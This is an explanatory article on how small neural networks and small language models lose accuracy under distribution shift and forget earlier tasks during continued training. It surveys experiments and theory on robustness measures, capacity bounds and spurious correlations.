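# Small AI models under distribution shift and continued training: robustness and catastrophic forgetting

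## Small models, changing data and continued training

A small AI model is a neural network with few parameters compared with others of its kind. Companies put such models into phones, laptops and cheap servers, where the inputs often differ from the training data. This difference, called distribution shift, may make the model less accurate. When developers train the model further to repair this, it may lose abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Both problems occur in networks of every size. Researchers measure the losses in different ways, which is partly why they disagree about whether small networks are affected more and, if so, whether their size is the cause.

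### How training works

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters (most of them also go by the name of weights). Let θ stand for all of them together. From an input x, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, the network computes a probability for each possible answer. Training is the search for values of θ that make the right answers probable. A loss function ℓ measures the error on one example. For classifiers and language models it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer y, so that a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. Over n training examples, developers minimise the average:

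L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

They do so by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, and each training step moves all parameters a little in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times. Each step lowers the loss on the current batch but can raise it on other data, and nothing in the rule protects what earlier training stored in the parameters.

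Modern models go through this procedure more than once. Pretraining is the first and longest run, on a very large and general collection of data. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and is a shorter run on examples of the desired behaviour, typically prompts paired with good answers. Developers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly as new data arrive, which is called continual adaptation.

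To see how far an update has changed a model, researchers often compare its output probabilities before and after. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same possible answers,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under q. Suppose a model used to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the order matters.

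### What counts as small

"Small" means different sizes for image models and language models. ResNet-50, for years a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, and MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones, has about 3.5 million. A language model with 1 billion parameters counts as small, though an image classifier of that size would be very large.

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. They chose the upper figure because models with 7 billion still ran mostly in data centres at the time, and they expected the limit to rise as devices gain memory. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*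 (2026), other definitions go up to 10 billion or replace the number with a requirement that the model run on consumer hardware with a tolerable delay. Most of the forgetting experiments relevant to model size used language models with 2 million to 3 billion parameters.

A model's size limits where it can run, mainly because of memory. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes up one byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 gigabytes. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) puts the practical limit for consumer devices at roughly 4 billion parameters. Larger models are also slower. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026), which tested models on mobile devices, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered in under half a second, while one with 2 billion took up to 3.2 seconds.

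A model on the device also works without a network connection, saves the provider server costs, and can handle private messages that the user would rather not send to a company. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses this last motive. However, logs, telemetry and an unprotected disk can still expose the data, as *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out. Lu and colleagues report that by 2024, Google, Samsung and Apple had all built small language models into their phones. But small models are less reliable. The developers in *Less Is More* wanted short answers in a fixed data format, and found that small models may stop in the middle of an answer or translate the field names into another language.

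### How the data can change

Let p(x, y) be the probability that input x appears with correct answer y in the training data, and let q(x, y) be the same probability when the model is in use. A distribution shift is any difference between p and q. This definition is too broad to be much help, because it also covers the case where every correct answer has become wrong. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

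In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. This occurs, for example, when people use a translation system trained on news articles to translate social media comments. The correct translation of a comment has not changed, but the training data contained few sentences like it. If developers know how much more common each kind of input has become, they can retrain the system with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in the training data and q(x) is its probability in the new data.

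Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a model diagnoses influenza from symptoms, and 80% of influenza patients have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 5% of all patients have influenza, the probability that a feverish patient has it is about 30%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with influenza to 30%, that probability rises to 77%. A model that still relies on the old frequencies will miss many cases. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between label shift and covariate shift as subtle. The example shows why, since feverish patients also become more common, and someone who looks only at the inputs could mistake one shift for the other.

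Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct answers. For example, some communities have reclaimed words that outsiders use as slurs, such as "queer", so whether a comment containing one is toxic depends on who wrote it and when. A toxicity filter may receive the same sentences as before and get more of them wrong. Reweighting the old examples does not help, because their labels are out of date.

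These three kinds describe whole populations of data, whereas a perturbation changes a single input without changing its correct answer. Natural corruptions are unintended, such as fog or motion blur in a photograph, background noise in a recording, or typing errors and stray capitals in a message. An adversarial perturbation is one that somebody has searched for because it makes the model fail, such as a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice that turns a correct classification into a wrong one. Accuracy on corrupted inputs is an average over accidental changes, while accuracy under attack is closer to a worst case, so a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. For images, researchers can limit the attacker by the numerical size of the change. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, since one short word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

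A model's accuracy under any of these shifts also depends on its accuracy on unshifted data. Researchers therefore use the term "effective robustness" for accuracy under shift beyond what the model's unshifted accuracy predicts.

### One model through an update

Suppose a bank gives its analysts a language model with 1 billion parameters, which runs on their laptops and helps them sort financial news. After a year or two, the news has changed and the model handles new material noticeably worse, so the bank trains it on recent documents, and later on another task. The analysts then notice that it has become worse at something it used to do well. Two experiments measured these two kinds of decline.

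In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse language models perform on text written after their training period. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on text from before the autumn of 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and amount of training data, but some of its data came from the test period. They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. On the largest news collection, the outdated model's perplexity was 21.3 and the control's was 18.4, a gap of 16%. The gap was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts, and it widened as the test text got further from the training period. Some of the worst predictions were for words that had newly come into frequent use, such as "Novichok". These words had a perplexity of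 about 110, compared with 22 for all words in the same collection. Outdated models also did substantially worse on questions about recent facts.

Larger models declined in the same way, and a smaller model with recent training data could beat one 60% larger without it. The 2021 models are old now, but adding parameters still can't supply facts that postdate the training data. The bank therefore has to choose between updating its model and replacing it. *When to Review* (2026) notes that further training costs much less than starting from scratch.

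In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about the same size: Google's Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Each model learned three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task and no examples from earlier tasks. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The first task was to classify central-bank statements as favouring higher interest rates, lower rates or neither. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.547. It started below the one in three expected from random guessing, so part of the gain may come from learning which label to print. After training on the second task, school science questions, Gemma's science score had hardly moved, from 0.657 to 0.663, but its accuracy on the central-bank statements had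 dropped by 0.237, almost three quarters of its earlier gain.

Qwen went through the same two stages with no measurable loss on the statements, and its science score rose by 0.140. Llama lost 0.023 on the statements. The three models are nearly equal in size, so parameter count cannot explain the difference. Paula and colleagues used one learning rate for all three and did not look for better settings, so some of Gemma's loss may be due to a poorly suited setting. Gemma had already changed more than the other two after the first task. On a fixed set of prompts not used in training, the KL divergence between its next-token predictions and those of the original model was 3.02, compared with 0.47 for Qwen and 0.49 for Llama. If the divergence was calculated with natural logarithms, a value of 3 means that the updated model typically gives a token it would now produce about twenty times the probability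 that the original model gave it.

The third task was arithmetic, and all three models got worse at it as they trained on it. Gemma ended at 0.136, well below the 0.371 it had scored before any of this training. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped writing out the steps that lead to it, though the experiment did not test this. Whatever the cause, the models failed to learn the task, which is a different problem from one task displacing another, and a single average over all tasks would not distinguish the two.

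Forgetting also occurs in web-scale pretraining. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a benchmark that trains models on one monthly web crawl after another. Models that trained only on the newest crawl became significantly worse at predicting the older ones. For some subjects this did no harm, because the old text was no longer useful.

### Stability and plasticity

Gemma and the bank's assistant face a conflict common to all learning systems. A network needs plasticity, the capacity to change in response to new data, and stability, the capacity to retain what it already does well. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that large weight changes disrupt the representations older tasks rely on, while a network whose weights stay fixed cannot learn anything new. One solution is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data combined. This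 works well, but it is slow and expensive, and it requires someone to have kept the old data.

Psychologists who used neural networks to model human memory discovered how severe the conflict can be. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, then the 17 that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a series of other networks.

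People forget too, but gradually, and French traced the difference to networks' use of one set of weights for every task. Sharing weights gives networks their central strength, the ability to generalise from what they have learned to new cases, but it also means that an adjustment for one task disturbs the others. This explanation makes some forgetting seem unavoidable, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) disputes. The paper argues that a model with enough capacity should be able to take in new data without changing its predictions on the old, provided that the loss function still includes the old data or a substitute for them. In its simplest demonstration, a language model with only 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one skill after another. When the training mixed in examples that the model itself had generated, it forgot none of the earlier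 skills. These four exercises on three-digit inputs are far simpler than the tasks a product must handle, and the paper notes that forgetting still depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset, and the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning.

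## Measuring how much a model loses under shift

Researchers measure the damage from a distribution shift in at least four ways, and a small model can do worse than a large one on some of these measures and equally well on another. Let a be a model's accuracy on ordinary test data, drawn from the same distribution as its training data, and let s be its accuracy on shifted data. The first three measures use only a and s. The fourth, effective robustness, also uses a baseline β(a), the typical shifted accuracy of models with ordinary accuracy a.

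In an invented example, a small image classifier's accuracy falls from 70% to 50% when the photographs change, and a large one's falls from 85% to 68%. Many other models are tested on the same photographs, and those that start at 70% typically also fall to 50%, while those that start at 85% typically fall to 68%.

| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | s | 50% | 68% |
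| Points lost | a − s | 20 | 17 |
| Share of accuracy lost | (a − s)/a | 29% | 20% |
| Effective robustness | s − β(a) | 0 | 0 |

The large model does better by the first three measures, but both models do as well under shift as their ordinary accuracy predicts. The small model does better if we compare the relative increase in errors. Its error rate grows by two thirds, from 30% to 50%, while the large model's more than doubles, from 15% to 32%.

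Users of a product notice its model's accuracy under shift, but that accuracy depends on both the effect of the shift and how good the model was beforehand. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust.

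Points lost has the opposite fault, since it favours models with little accuracy to lose. A model that guesses at random loses nothing. Dividing by ordinary accuracy only partly corrects this, because it ignores the accuracy of guessing. On a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, a fall from 60% to 50% removes the model's entire advantage over guessing, but it counts as a loss of only 17%. Accuracy can also be a poor measure under label shift, so *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which examines tabular data, compares models by macro F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

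Effective robustness removes the influence of ordinary accuracy, so it does not show how accurate a model is. It can rise when a model becomes less accurate on both ordinary and shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the shifted accuracy of a modified model minus that of the original. They found that effective robustness can be positive while relative robustness is negative for adversarial training, which is training on images altered to fool the model. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without it.

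### Why ordinary accuracy predicts so much

The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the most influential one comes from Taori and colleagues. They tested 204 image classifiers in 213 settings. All the models could sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. The baseline came from the 78 models trained on ImageNet's usual training set without any special measure for robustness. The study concentrated on natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images from another source. One such set is ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could.

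Because accuracy cannot go above 100%, a straight line fits badly near the top of the scale. Taori and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy to its logit, logit(a) = log[a/(1 − a)], and fitted

logit(β(a)) = m · logit(a) + c

In the invented example, m would be about 0.85 and c about −0.72. Researchers usually measure how well such a line fits with r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet (household objects in unusual settings), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Different architectures were hardly any more robust than their ordinary accuracy predicted.

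*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and to other tasks. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, r² was 0.997 on a newly collected test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it was 0.984 on images from later years. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, often fell on the same line as deep networks.

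When Miller and colleagues varied model size and other settings one at a time within a family of models, the models moved along the line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data. The same happened when they stopped training early or used as little as 1% of the training data. Thus a small model's loss under shift mostly follows from its lower ordinary accuracy, and a small model that matched a large one on ordinary data should match it on shifted data too.

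A simple theoretical case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, and the inputs of each are spread normally around a centre, +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x of the input's features and answers according to its sign. For inputs of the first class, this sum has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

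a = Φ(w·μ / σ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift multiply the centres by α, multiply the spread by γ, and also move the centres some distance in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so this last movement hardly affects the weighted sum. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(s) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(a)

This is a straight line after the transformation Φ⁻¹, which behaves much like the logit. The line does not depend on the classifier's weights, so every linear classifier falls on it, however it was trained.

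The formula also shows why counting accuracy points lost can mislead. With α/γ = 0.7, the ratio Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, a classifier with 70% ordinary accuracy drops to about 64% under shift, one with 90% to about 82%, and one with 99% to about 95%. The middle classifier loses the most points, though all three have zero effective robustness. Whether a small model loses more points than a large one can therefore depend on where the two lie on the line.

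If a network has low ordinary accuracy because it has too few parameters for the task, its size is still the underlying cause of its errors on shifted data. In the invented example, a company that installs the small model gets wrong answers for half its photographs, even though the model's effective robustness is zero.

### Exceptions to the line

Among accurate models, the main exceptions in the study by Taori and colleagues were trained on far more data than the rest. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and one trained partly on 300 million images from a Google collection had 1.1. These gains are small for so much data, and another network trained on the same Google collection scored −0.23. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left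 effective robustness unchanged, so the content of the extra data may matter more than the amount.

Miller and colleagues also found that pretraining on other data had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line when fine-tuned for satellite images, but followed a different one when fine-tuned to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs. This complicates comparisons of model size, because the largest models have often also had the most varied training data. A large model may lie above the line because of its data rather than its size.

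On some shifts, the results did not fit a useful line. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new samples. Random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an r² of 0.44. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that real images vary more in some directions than in others, so noise of equal strength in every direction changes the shape of the data as well as its spread. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, r² rose to 0.93.

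Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer, can be enough to cause this. In that case, a small model with lower ordinary accuracy could be the safer choice.

The way researchers build a test set can also make weaker models look much worse than they are. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. Above that level, each additional point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Comparing a phone model with a large model on this set alone would show a huge gap, but much of it would come from the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter.

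### Question answering

Language models show a similar pattern, with one exception that involves size. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most had been adapted to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested the models on 15 other collections, which included questions about Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles. They scored answers by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

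Fully fine-tuned models followed the same line regardless of architecture. To isolate the effect of size, Awadalla and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two early language model families, BERT and GPT-2, keeping design and pretraining data the same within each family. Size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness.

The exception appeared when the models learned from only a few examples. In that setting, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which have more than a billion parameters but would count as small language models today, were more robust than the smaller models. Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture explained the difference, because the two models also differed from most of the smaller ones in architecture and the experiment included no other models of their size. Their advantage shrank as the number of training examples rose from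 16 to 1,024, which suggests that some of it came from abilities they had before fine-tuning.

The same study shows that a model can have higher effective robustness than another without doing better under shift. Models that received a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, lay well above the line of the fine-tuned models. Yet the best of them only equalled the best fine-tuned model on the shifted collections, and its effective robustness was higher because it was more than 10 points worse on SQuAD. A developer who cared about both kinds of question would have chosen the fine-tuned model.

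### Mild and severe shifts

All four measures can change with the strength of the shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten increasing levels of noise to images of handwritten digits. They used clean images and images with the mildest noise to train two networks, one with about 370,000 parameters and a ResNet-50 with nearly 70 times as many. For each training method they tried 20 combinations of starting weights and settings, then followed the three models that did best at noise level 4. The table gives the average accuracy of these models for ordinary training and for Mixup, which trains on blends of examples.

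| Network and training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Small, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

With ordinary training, the small network lost 30 points of accuracy between noise levels 4 and 5, and the ResNet-50 lost 13. Between levels 5 and 6, the small network lost 21 points and the ResNet-50 lost 29, though the small network still lost a larger share of its remaining accuracy (44% compared with 35%). An evaluation that stopped at level 5 would have overstated the ResNet-50's robustness to noise.

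With mixup, however, the small network beat the large one at every level shown. Li and colleagues report nine training methods in detail, and in six of them the small network lost a smaller share of its accuracy between levels 4 and 6. The averages cover only three models each, and some vary widely. The two networks also differ in design. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that smaller networks degrade faster. When Li and colleagues compare the best models at each level, larger networks help somewhat under strong noise but do not eliminate the brittleness.

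Large-scale pretraining did not prevent sudden drops either. Li and colleagues took CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images with captions, and trained only a final layer on clean digits. It then matched a network trained from scratch on those digits. But at the first level of noise, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind that network. The researchers suspect that such noise was rare in CLIP's training images.

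### Evidence from newer models

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) repeated the graded-shift test on more than 40 classifiers, with more realistic changes than pixel noise. They used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, to pictures from 100 ImageNet categories at five strengths. Ordinary and shifted accuracy still rose together, but how closely depended on the kind and strength of the shift. The slope of the line relating them could also change with strength, so a baseline fitted to light snow may be wrong for heavy snow. For some shifts, the ranking of the models changed too.

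Larger models tended to lose less, which Dünkel and colleagues attribute to their higher ordinary accuracy. In one family, DeiT-3, they found a correlation of −0.358 between size and shifted accuracy after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. Taken at face value, that would mean extra parameters do slight harm, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. The small and huge versions of DeiT-3 both scored 92% on unshifted pictures, but at the greatest shift strength they scored 77% and 81%, a gap that ordinary accuracy cannot explain. The unshifted pictures may have been too easy to reveal a difference that a harder test would have shown.

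A model could also close this gap without being large. The small version of DINOv2, a family pretrained on images without labels, went from 92% to 81%, as did the huge DeiT-3. Five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers all ended between 72% and 75%, and their accuracy did not consistently rise with size.

These results support a looser version of the line for newer image classifiers, but they do not establish whether it holds for current language models. A language model pretrained on much of the web has no obvious set of ordinary data to use as a baseline, because its training text may already include both "ordinary" and "shifted" data. Miller and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem with pretrained image models.

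Where the line does hold, it helps developers choose between models. But they can't use it to find a model's accuracy on shifted data unless they already have shifted examples with known answers, because fitting the line requires them (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, *Agreement-on-the-Line*). Developers can try to estimate the accuracy without such answers, for instance from the model's confidence or from how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well for artificial corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts. A bank that wants to know how much accuracy its model has lost on this year's news therefore still needs people to label a sample of that news.

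## Why fewer parameters can make a network less robust

A small network's loss under shift mostly follows from its lower ordinary accuracy. The capacity argument gives a reason why it might lose more than that. Capacity here means how complex a function a network can represent, and the argument has three premises:

1. A function that fits the training data and also stays stable around each input is more complex than one that merely fits the data.
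2. A network needs more parameters to represent the more complex function.
3. A small network does not have enough of them.

If all three hold, a small network can be accurate on ordinary data and still fail when its inputs change slightly. The argument comes from research on adversarial perturbations and is strongest for them.

### Stability makes the task harder

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate the first premise with a drawing. Two classes of points lie on a plane, and a straight line separates them. Around each point is a square that contains all the small changes an attacker may make. Some of the squares cross the line, so a boundary that keeps every square on the correct side has to bend. To train networks with such boundaries, they replaced the ordinary average loss with

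min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes. For each example, the computer searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed example. This is adversarial training.

Researchers tested the effect of capacity on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify the digits through ordinary training, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave the same answer to every image. Larger networks learned the task, and their loss under attack kept falling as they grew. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimated from the published graph that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000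 parameters.

A network needs capacity to be both stable and accurate, and how much it needs depends on the data. Stability alone takes almost no capacity, because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, an adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST, but their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, kept only 45.8%.

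Capacity also helps little without suitable training. The same MNIST network, trained in the ordinary way, scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under a simple attack. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argued that the adversarially trained networks left much of their capacity unused, and that surplus capacity makes a network easier to attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted some attacks better but were no safer against another kind, so part of the apparent benefit of size may depend on which attack researchers choose. However, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 94% accuracy against a version of that other attack.

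### How many parameters a stable function needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved a form of the second premise. They measured stability by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 10, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 can change the output by at most 1. A large L means that the function is steep somewhere, so a small change to the input may have a large effect.

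Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples, each consisting of d numbers. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters has a limited effect on the function, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output of any function with a small L is close to its average for nearly all inputs. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property, for example, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
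- The correct answers contain noise, meaning variation that the inputs cannot explain. Its variance is σ².

If the network's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε, it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The proof starts with a single function, chosen without looking at the data, and answers that are randomly +1 or −1. If L is small, the function's output is nearly constant, so it will rarely give +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite set of them approximates the rest closely enough, and log N for that set is roughly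 p. So unless p is at least about nd/L², the network almost certainly cannot fit the data with an L that small.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with 470,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 10. Reducing it to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, a hundred times as many.

The value of 10 shows how the bound scales, not the network's actual minimum steepness. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the constants, which include a factor of ε/512 and a logarithm. With these included, the guaranteed minimum in this example would be below 0.02, even under favourable assumptions. The right value of d is also uncertain, because handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. With an effective dimension of 15, at the low end of the range that Bubeck and Sellke consider, √(nd/p) falls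 to 1.4.

They also estimated that classifying ImageNet images robustly would take 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. The networks that researchers were training for this purpose had 0.1 to 1 billion. If the estimate is right, both a phone model and a standard large classifier are far too small to classify these images robustly.

Developers can avoid the bound by stopping training before the network begins to fit the noise. Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid it, because the bound covers every function the small network can represent. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes two of the assumptions, so the result does not depend entirely on the idealised setting. Because the result is only a lower bound, extra parameters make a smoother function possible but do not guarantee that training will produce one.

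### Natural shift is a different problem

The Lipschitz constant depends on a function's steepest point, while accuracy under natural shift is an average over the inputs users send. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average if it is steep in a few rare places. An attacker would look for those places, but fog or a new writing style may seldom produce inputs there. A natural shift can also move an input much further than an attacker is allowed to, in which case stability near the original input helps little.

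Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the average error of a simplified network. Its first layer produces random features that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose pattern of variation changes between training and use, while the rule that produces the answers stays the same. If the shift makes the task harder and the network has more features than training examples, adding features never widens the gap between its errors on shifted and unshifted data.

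In the same setting, the two errors lie on a straight line:

shifted error = E₀ + slope × ordinary error

When a shift makes the task harder, the line relating error on shifted data to error on the original data has a slope of at least 1. As the network grows, it moves along this line and both errors fall, much as Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers. Increasing the network's size therefore reduces the damage from the shift without giving the network any effective robustness.

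The theorem does not cover networks with fewer features than examples, where the linear relation does not hold. Small language models are usually pretrained on far more tokens than they have parameters, so it is unclear how much the theorem applies to them. The benefit of extra parameters also depends on the kind of shift. According to *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024), extra parameters in linear regression protect against changes in the minor directions of the data, but not against changes in the main directions that carry the signal.

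### When larger networks do worse

A larger network can do worse under shift if its training data contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in two image datasets in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blonde hair, and very few of the blonde people were men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. They recorded each network's error on the group it classified worst, such as blonde men or waterbirds on land.

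One study gave examples from rare groups more weight in training, so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network trained on CelebA then had an error of 25.6% in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The larger models still had lower average error on both datasets.

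Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. A large network can fit every training example either by using the background and memorising the few birds that appear against an unusual one, or by using the bird itself and memorising every picture in which the bird is hard to recognise. If the background is a clear signal and exceptions are rare, using the background requires less memorisation, so training tends towards that solution. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight on rare groups pushes it to use the bird.

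In simulations, larger models did worse on rare groups only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was more informative than the real one. With groups of equal size, larger models did better. Reducing each CelebA group to the size of the smallest left only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the best small network trained on all the data. When the rare groups were neither given extra weight nor made equal in size to the others, networks of every size did badly on them.

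The two theories can both be right because they concern different data and different errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues studied data in which the answer depends on all the input directions in a random way, so there is no easy substitute for the true rule, and they averaged the error over all inputs. Sagawa and colleagues studied data with an easy substitute that works for most training examples, and measured the error where it fails. A developer therefore needs to know whether the new inputs will break a pattern that helped the model fit the training data.

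### Language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size more directly. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. After fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, they used an automated search to find short strings of text that changed its answers. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which removes much of the influence of ordinary accuracy.

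On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Their accuracies without the attack were 86% and 96%, so the comparison is not quite like for like. On spam detection, where the smallest and largest both scored at least 98%, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that involved judging which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of the four classification tasks, but not on spam and not clearly on the fourth.

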